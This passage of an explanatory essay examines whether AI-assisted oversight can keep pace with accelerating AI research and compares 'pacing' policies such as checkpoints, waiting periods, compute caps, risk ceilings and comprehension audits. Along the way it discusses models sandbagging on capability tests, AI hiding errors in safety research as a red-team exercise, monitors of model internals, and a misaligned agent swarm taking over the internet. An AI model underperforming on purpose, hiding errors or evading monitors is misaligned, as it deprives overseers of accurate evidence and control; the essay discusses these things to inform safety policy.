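One of several ideas for dealing with this is to train AI on research tasks that people can check and hope that it does equally well on those they can't. Bowkis and colleagues credit Carlsmith with suggesting that researchers could learn enough about how training generalises to predict when this will work. Without that understanding, researchers couldn't tell directly whether it had worked.

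Another idea is debate, which Shah and colleagues plan to concentrate on. Two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's answers, and a person judges the argument. This works if exposing a lie is easier than keeping it hidden. Shah and colleagues describe mixed early evidence. People found more bugs in AI-written code when they could read an AI's criticisms of it, but a weak AI judge with the same information as the debaters did no better after listening to a debate than when it answered the question directly. Those experiments used much older models, so today's models could do better. Bowkis and colleagues object that existing forms of debate lack a good way to combine many uncertain and related pieces of evidence, which a safety assessment has to do.

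Developers could rely less on AI's own account of its work if they could see what was happening inside it. In *The Checklist* (2024), Bowman wrote that major successes in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, could provide some of the most trustworthy evidence that a system was safe. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain its models completely, a goal that has proved difficult, and now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

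Part of Anthropic's new approach is to translate a model's internal activity into text. This has worked better, and monitors based on it already run in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for these monitors is still growing, because models' written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what the models are doing.

### Will safety work keep pace?

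Bowman's case for relying on AI is that there will be a period when it can replace human safety researchers but still mostly succeeds in ways that people can at least loosely understand. Developers won't need perfect alignment during this period, because they won't trust AI with the most important decisions and will probably catch misbehaviour before it becomes a catastrophe. They can therefore use AI to develop safeguards for the much stronger systems that follow.

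In *The Checklist*, Bowman doesn't promise that this will work. He writes that if adequate safeguards exist by the time AI is broadly superhuman, it will probably be because AI sped up safety research beforehand. He also warns that the useful period might end abruptly. Its length depends on the doubling time. If three doublings separate AI that can do the research from AI that people can no longer follow, the period lasts a year when capability doubles every four months, but only three months when it doubles every month. Three months allows at most nine consecutive ten-day human stages like those in the example.

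The AI Futures Project is much less hopeful. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even allowing for companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up the research with AI. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The complaint that these plans are vague has some force, since even Shah and colleagues, whose plan is unusually detailed, call it a research agenda with many problems still to solve.

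How much time AI could save depends on how much of the remaining work only people can do. If the work would take people ten years unaided, it would take two and a half years with the fourfold speedup from the example, and 20 months at the sixfold limit. Both are longer than a single year of very fast progress. Someone who shares Bowman's view could reply that the human share will shrink as people learn which kinds of AI research they can trust, and that AI may find better approaches as well as work faster. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that people can't safely learn this by trial and error if one bad assessment could be catastrophic.

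The two sides also have different standards. Bowman asks for alignment good enough to get useful research out of AI under close supervision, while Lifland wants high confidence about superintelligence. The experiments so far give fairly good evidence that Bowman's standard can be met, at least for faults that people know how to measure, but little evidence that Lifland's can. Chen and colleagues accept that their method has no target when a fault is new or so rare that nobody has built a test for it, and they suggest training AI to predict such faults from earlier generations of models. That might help, but developers would have to judge the predictions before they had seen the faults.

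On present evidence, AI can probably speed up the measurable parts of oversight enough to match a twofold acceleration in capability research, if companies give it the computing power. Nobody has shown that it could match a tenfold acceleration. That is unlikely while people still make the final judgements, because their work limits the overall speed, and the experiments so far give no reason to hand those judgements to AI.

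Developers could test the defence before they have to rely on it. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an AI hide errors in a body of safety research and another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. A company could repeat this with each generation of models, recording what share of the errors the second team finds and how long it takes. If the time falls as fast as the doubling time and the share holds steady, oversight is keeping pace for errors of that kind. If the share falls along with the time, the company is only looking less carefully. The exercise would still miss errors that neither the first team nor its AI had thought of.

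## Choosing what to do when oversight falls behind

A developer whose oversight has fallen behind can try to widen its safety margin, but if capability is growing faster and faster, that gains little time. The other remedy is to slow the growth of capability, which people in the field now call pacing. In the July 2026 open letter Pacing the Frontier, AI company staff asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories the day after the letter appeared, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it by then.

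The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, has pointed out that the request could cover many different policies. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) warns that unless somebody works out definitions and ways to enforce them now, policymakers will adopt a flawed version later. Several people have since proposed specific rules, which differ most in what they limit.

| Rule | What it limits | What it leaves free |
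|---|---|---|
| Capability checkpoint | How far capability can rise before safeguards are ready | How quickly a company gets from one checkpoint to the next |
| Waiting period | How soon a new model can help to build its successor | How much stronger the successor is |
| Compute allocation | The computing power that goes into capability research | How much progress each unit of computing power brings |
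| Risk ceiling | The danger that outside assessors estimate | Speed, while the estimate stays low |
| Comprehension audit | How much work a company can release without understanding it | Progress that its staff do understand |

### Checkpoints and conditional thresholds

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave two reasons for slowing down. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in OpenAI's July incident could be able to take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on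 alignment.

Bodkin and colleagues describe Amodei's September proposal as using capability checkpoints. A checkpoint is a level of capability that a company may not pass until its safeguards meet some standard. Checkpoints enforce continuity relative to oversight more directly than any other rule. If the safety margin is threefold, checkpoints at time horizons of 16, 48 and 144 hours would keep every step within that margin, whether the step took a year or a week.

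Checkpoints depend on good measurements, and a company learns how capable a model is only after training at least part of it. If a run that was expected to produce a 40-hour model produces an 80-hour one, the company has already passed the 48-hour checkpoint, and the rule can only stop it from using the model. Spacing the checkpoints more closely than the margin requires would leave room for such surprises.

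Companies might also game the metric by training models to underperform deliberately on tests of AI research, as the AI Futures Project suggests. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model briefly on the tested tasks, which should bring out a hidden ability. They could also have AI search the company's research for attempts to teach models to hide what they can do. Some private benchmarks would help too. A more ordinary problem is that tests become outdated, as METR's did within about three months, and companies can't be held to a checkpoint beyond the range that the tests can measure.

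IFP proposes a conditional version of the rule. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move staff and computing power out of that research and into serving customers, building new applications, or making further automation safer. IFP wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines in advance on the thresholds, the level of human oversight, and how companies would remain commercially viable.

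IFP doesn't argue that today's automation justifies triggering the rule. This makes agreement easier, because someone who doubts that AI research will ever accelerate out of control can accept a rule they expect never to apply. But IFP also says that paced progress might still be much faster than today's. A team that already sees 2.8-fold growth in each six-month cycle could therefore exceed its margin before the company crossed any threshold.

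Thresholds that depend on the pace of research are also hard to apply, because the pace is so hard to measure. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up was about 1.3 to 3, so a rule that applied at 2 would have left the company and its evaluators arguing about whether it applied. It also takes months to establish that the pace has changed, so the rule would take effect some time after the pace had risen. Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on automation, but neither has proposed a value at which those figures would trigger limits.

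### How long a wait has to be

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for US legislation. He wants risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in each company, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Under the terms Lifland quotes, a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not be used to make future models more capable for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

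Anthropic is trying a 14-day delay on its own. During that time it won't use the new model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, though it can still use it for safety research. Under the AI Futures Project's much longer delay, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

To see the effect of these waits, suppose each generation needs 30 days of work once the newest model is available to help. The growth columns show how much capability would rise in a year if each generation were 1.5 times or three times as capable as the last.

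| Wait | Time per generation | Generations a year | Growth with 1.5-fold steps | Growth with threefold steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 44 days | 8.3 | 29-fold | about 9,000-fold |
| 75 days | 105 days | 3.5 | 4.1-fold | 46-fold |
| 270 days | 300 days | 1.2 | 1.6-fold | 3.8-fold |

A wait limits the number of steps but not their size. A company that responded to a 75-day wait by making each generation three times as capable as the last would progress faster than one that had a 14-day wait and made each generation 1.5 times as capable. A company might also avoid the wait by dividing one large gain into many small updates, since Amodei's wait applies only to significantly more capable models.

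In the example, a 14-day wait leaves a month and a half between finished models, and a 90-day wait leaves four months. If an oversight cycle takes three to six months, only the nine-month wait would reliably let a team complete the cycle for one generation before the next is finished.

The example also assumes that older models contribute nothing during the wait, which makes waits look more effective than they are. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests waits in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were short because research continued with the best AI model already in use, which was only slightly behind the new one.

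The faster AI is getting better at research, the more it matters to be slightly behind. If AI's boost to research speed doubles every D days and a company has to use models that are L days old, its research runs at 2^(−L/D) times the speed it would otherwise have.

| Age of the models in use | Boost doubles every year | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% slower | 8% slower | 27% slower |
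| 75 days | 13% slower | 35% slower | 82% slower |
| 270 days | 40% slower | 79% slower | over 99% slower |

These figures are rough. They leave out the research people could do without AI, so they overstate the effect of long waits. They also leave out the further delay that builds up when slower research makes new models arrive later. But they show why the AI Futures Project likes this kind of rule. It has little downside if AI research never takes off, so sceptics have less reason to oppose it, and it slows development most when progress is fastest.

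Amodei compares the wait to a control rod that stops the loop of AI improving AI from "accelerating out of control". The growth equation from DeepMind's plan partly supports him. If AI does all the research with models that are L days old, the equation becomes

dA/dt = k A(t)^(1−β) A(t−L)^λ

Even if λ is larger than β, A can no longer become infinite at a finite date, because the research effort over the next L days depends only on models that already exist. But growth can still speed up from one waiting period to the next, so it can eventually exceed any fixed safety margin. This is a good argument for giving an agency the power to lengthen the wait.

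### "Too short"

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day promise almost worthless. He supposes that six more generations separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. He calls this optimistic because it assumes that nothing progresses during the waits, and Gould and Bostock's figure is indeed less than half as long.

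Lifland is more supportive but also wants a longer wait. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are on the high side because they assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

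Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step. He also points to a larger sacrifice. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had forced the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

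By contrast, Lifland uses his model to estimate that the delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continued. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both views can be right, because a six-week delay can make a company lose its lead over a rival while barely changing when the whole field reaches a given capability.

A delay may also be useful even if it doesn't postpone superintelligence, for example by giving people six weeks to finish securing a model. Judged this way, the training delay looks better than its critics suggest. The 14-day wait still looks poor, because a team could hardly find the cause of a serious fault in that time, let alone fix it and check the repair.

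Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever others do. Amodei's case for a law depends on the opposite view, that a company that slows down alone loses its place to less careful ones. Anthropic could at least reduce the disagreement by lengthening its own wait until it was clear how much the delay hurt the company, since fourteen days is too short to show whether it could sustain a wait of sixty.

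### Limits on computing power

A compute allocation rule slows capabilities research by limiting the chips available for it. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies would still earn revenue from customers, which would limit the financial harm. If they had to use 100 percent of their computing power to serve customers, the rule would amount to a pause.

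Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to check whether companies follow such a rule. Companies would log every job their chips run, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. In their example of a company under no limit, capability research uses 64 percent of the computing power and serving customers uses 19 percent. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

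Limiting research to a fixed share of a company's computing power constrains it less as the company buys more chips. Lowering the share from 64 percent to 15 percent cuts research computing a little over fourfold. But if the company's total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, 15 percent of the new total would equal the original 64 percent after about 19 months. The AI Futures Project similarly objects that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, though people need the time most later.

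*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a LessWrong post by elifland and romeo (2026), slightly favours compute caps but recommends combining them with deployment lags if politics allows. The two rules complement each other because a cap slows research immediately, while a lag keeps working later and does better at higher capabilities.

Lifting a cap can be dangerous. If a company raised research's share of its computing from 15 percent back to 64 percent overnight, its research computing would jump more than fourfold, breaking the assumption in DeepMind's plan that inputs rise gradually. The AI Futures Project worries most about this happening with international agreements, which could leave large amounts of computing power ready for a very fast takeoff if they collapsed. A rule that raised the cap in small steps wouldn't cause a jump itself, but it couldn't prevent one if the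 agreement broke down.

### Telling safety research from capability research

A company that has to use a quarter of its computing power for safety has an incentive to call other work safety research. Much research can make a model both safer and more useful, such as work on getting it to follow instructions better. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from other work, because the company knows much more about the work than the regulator does.

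To discourage companies from using their safety allocation for capability research, the AI Futures Project would make them publish the code and results of everything they run on it. A company would then gain little from doing capability research there, since it would fund the work alone and share the benefit with its competitors. But safety researchers may avoid studying the company's newest methods, which most need study, in case they leak. The AI Futures Project would therefore let auditors approve exceptions, and would start with an allocation of about 5 percent, small enough that it wouldn't matter much if the company misused all of it.

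Dean and Larsen instead count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. This makes cheating harder but discourages useful safety work that also improves capabilities. They would have companies describe a random sample of about 30 of their other projects in each disclosure, so that outsiders could judge whether those projects were labeled correctly.

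They also admit that the basic auditing method isn't strong enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company with a 15 percent cap might be using 21 percent. Some cheating would also take place outside the company's own chips, for example if it bought training data that another firm had used its computing power to produce. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations, and rely on whistleblowers and harsh penalties as well as auditors.

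In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether slowing capability research is the best way to free up computing power for safety research. In Gan's economic model, a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while moving it from capability research delays them and gives safety knowledge more time to build up.

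Gan finds that shifting spending from serving customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent when the initial risk is lower. The best rule that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. Almost all the benefit in this model therefore comes from doing more safety work rather than from slowing capability research.

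Gan's argument is a serious challenge to pacing, but it depends on computing power producing safety knowledge. If human judgement limits safety research, more chips will add little and time will matter more. Gan also limits how long the regulator can delay any capability, so the argument doesn't cover the very long slowdowns that Lifland wants.

### Making progress depend on evidence

Some proposals limit danger directly instead of limiting speed, which is only a proxy for it. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed risk ceiling, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk from each company's work over a future period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. Companies above the ceiling would have to change what they were doing.

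In the group's example, development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation could cut this to about 40 percent while keeping the US ahead of China. With three leading companies, each could run at most about a 1 percent risk of takeover a month, for a combined risk of 40 percent after roughly 17 months. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

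A ceiling on risk gives a company credit for safety measures, which a speed limit does not. The company could stay below the ceiling by choosing safer but less efficient training methods or by withdrawing a misaligned model, and it could go faster when it had good evidence of safety. But nobody knows how to measure risks of this kind, so the choice of assessors could matter more than what they find. Suppose one assessor estimates 0.3 percent a month and another 3 percent. If their estimates count equally, the average is 1.65 percent and the company has to act. If the more optimistic assessor has four-fifths of the weight, the average is 0.84 percent and the company can carry on.

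In the summer, the AI Futures Project called a well-run ceiling its best guess at the ideal rule. It has since argued that rules based on safety assessments are not the right way to pace AI development at present, and Lifland prefers caps on research computing. Such caps seem sensible for now, since auditors can count chips more reliably than they can estimate the chance of extinction.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which use evidence that is easier to collect. Auditors choose a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and question the researchers responsible for it much as examiners question a doctoral student. The researchers can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer. At least one of them has to understand each important part. They get short notice of the meeting, so they have little time to cram.

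If they fail, the company can't release anything that depends on the work, even internally, until they have fixed the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. The audit therefore protects the human part of the oversight cycle, because a company that shortens its reviews by having staff approve work they haven't understood risks getting caught.

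Auditing a small random sample can show whether staff have widely stopped understanding the work. If they don't understand a quarter of it, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. This holds whether the company produces a hundred pieces of research or ten thousand, so audits can keep up with a growing volume of AI-written work better than line-by-line review can. Small samples are much worse at finding rare problems. If only 5 percent of the work would fail, 17 audits would find no failures about 42 percent of the time, and reaching a 99 percent chance of finding one would take 90 audits.

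A team could also pass the audit, understand all its code, and still train a misaligned model. Bodkin and colleagues don't expect researchers to explain a model's internal workings or the root causes of its behaviour, because nobody in the industry fully can. But the first problem may be that too many teams fail. If many researchers barely read code any more, an honest audit could halt much of a company's work at once, and the company would then press the auditors to lower their standards.

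### Who watches the companies

All these rules depend on people who can resist that pressure. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's September plan would let the industry regulate itself and would impose Anthropic's existing practices on other companies. Karpf objects mainly to the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government forces them to, under threat of heavy fines.

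Pay is a practical worry. Evaluators who work beside Anthropic's staff and have the same skills, but earn a fifth as much, will eventually apply for jobs there. If the company's investors match the salaries, the evaluators are hardly independent. Karpf thinks the result would probably resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron more than bank supervision.

Amodei's November essay addresses part of this. He now wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should mostly be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would be unlikely to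 ask for the last two. But the essay's proposals alone don't remove the attraction of an industry salary.

The rules also differ in how easily a government could abuse them. The AI Futures Project points out that a compute cap applies equally to every company, and it is fairly clear when one cheats. A risk assessment depends on judgement, so an official could use it to punish a disfavoured company without anyone being able to prove bias. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes, not any single lab, should decide the pace of AI. That is reasonable, but an elected government could still misuse a vague rule.

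### Would China overtake?

Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The same concern applies, to a lesser degree, to any rule that slows only American companies. The AI Futures Project estimated that the US leads by four to eight months in raw capabilities, but that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods.

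On Lifland's estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use two to five months of that year, and a 15 percent cap on research computing would use about all of it. International agreement could add years, which is why Lifland wants the US to stop AI research as soon as possible, offer China a deal, and resume slowly only if the deal fails. Without a deal, the US might gain one year, the low end of the one or two that Amodei hopes for, but not the many years that Lifland wants.

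Parrack (2026), writing for Forethought in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about the lead and sees the real American advantage as having about nine times as much AI computing power. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly determines how much research a country can do, so a country with more of it can catch up faster. This advantage could shrink if export controls on chips failed.

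The argument works better for waits than for caps. If both countries spent 64 percent of their computing power on capability research and only the US cut its share to 15 percent, its advantage in research computing would fall from nine to one to about two to one. The US would still be ahead and could speed up again if it noticed the need in time, but a government reassured by the nine-to-one figure might not notice.

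Racing also risks losing the lead. The AI Futures Project doubts that US companies can keep a determined foreign state out of their systems, so China might soon steal a model built in a hurry. If companies use a slowdown to improve security, as Anthropic says it did with its six weeks, they could have a larger lead over China when AI becomes superhuman.

An agreement between the two countries would require each to know that the other was complying. IFP thinks that the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce domestic rules, but that governments need better technology to verify compliance with international ones. It wants the US to start developing that technology now.

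### Signs that a rule is working

The best evidence comes from three dates for each model: when the company finished training it, when the oversight cycle on it ended, and when it began helping with capability research. The safety team is getting the time it needs if the oversight cycle regularly ends before the model begins that research, but if the model keeps starting first, the wait is too short, however many days the law requires. Regulators could ask for these dates under any of the rules.

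If a rule is working, some models should also be delayed, some research should fail an audit before passing a later one, and assessors should sometimes refuse approval. If they never refuse, everything might be safe, but the thresholds might also be too high, or the assessors might expect to work for the company soon. Records of where assessors go when they leave would help distinguish between these explanations.

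Companies that game the rules also leave evidence. If a company says it has moved a large share of its computing power into safety but its models improve as fast as before, some of the safety work is probably capability research, or the company has found another source of progress. If capabilities jump on the day a wait ends, staff may have prepared work during the wait to run as soon as it was over. A model needs a closer look if it stays just under a checkpoint on the official tests while employees give it harder and harder jobs. So does a company that decides more and more of its models are too minor for the wait to apply.

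Testers should check that growth per cycle stays within the safety margin by measuring it on the strongest internal models as well as public ones, and by continuing to test old safeguards on new models. A regulator who raises a threshold after a company has crossed it should have to publish the evidence for doing so.

A company can follow every rule and still fall behind, in which case its backlog will grow. If two models are awaiting the end of their oversight cycles this year and five are next year, the company is still building models faster than it can check them. The wait should then get longer or the allocation smaller until the backlog shrinks.
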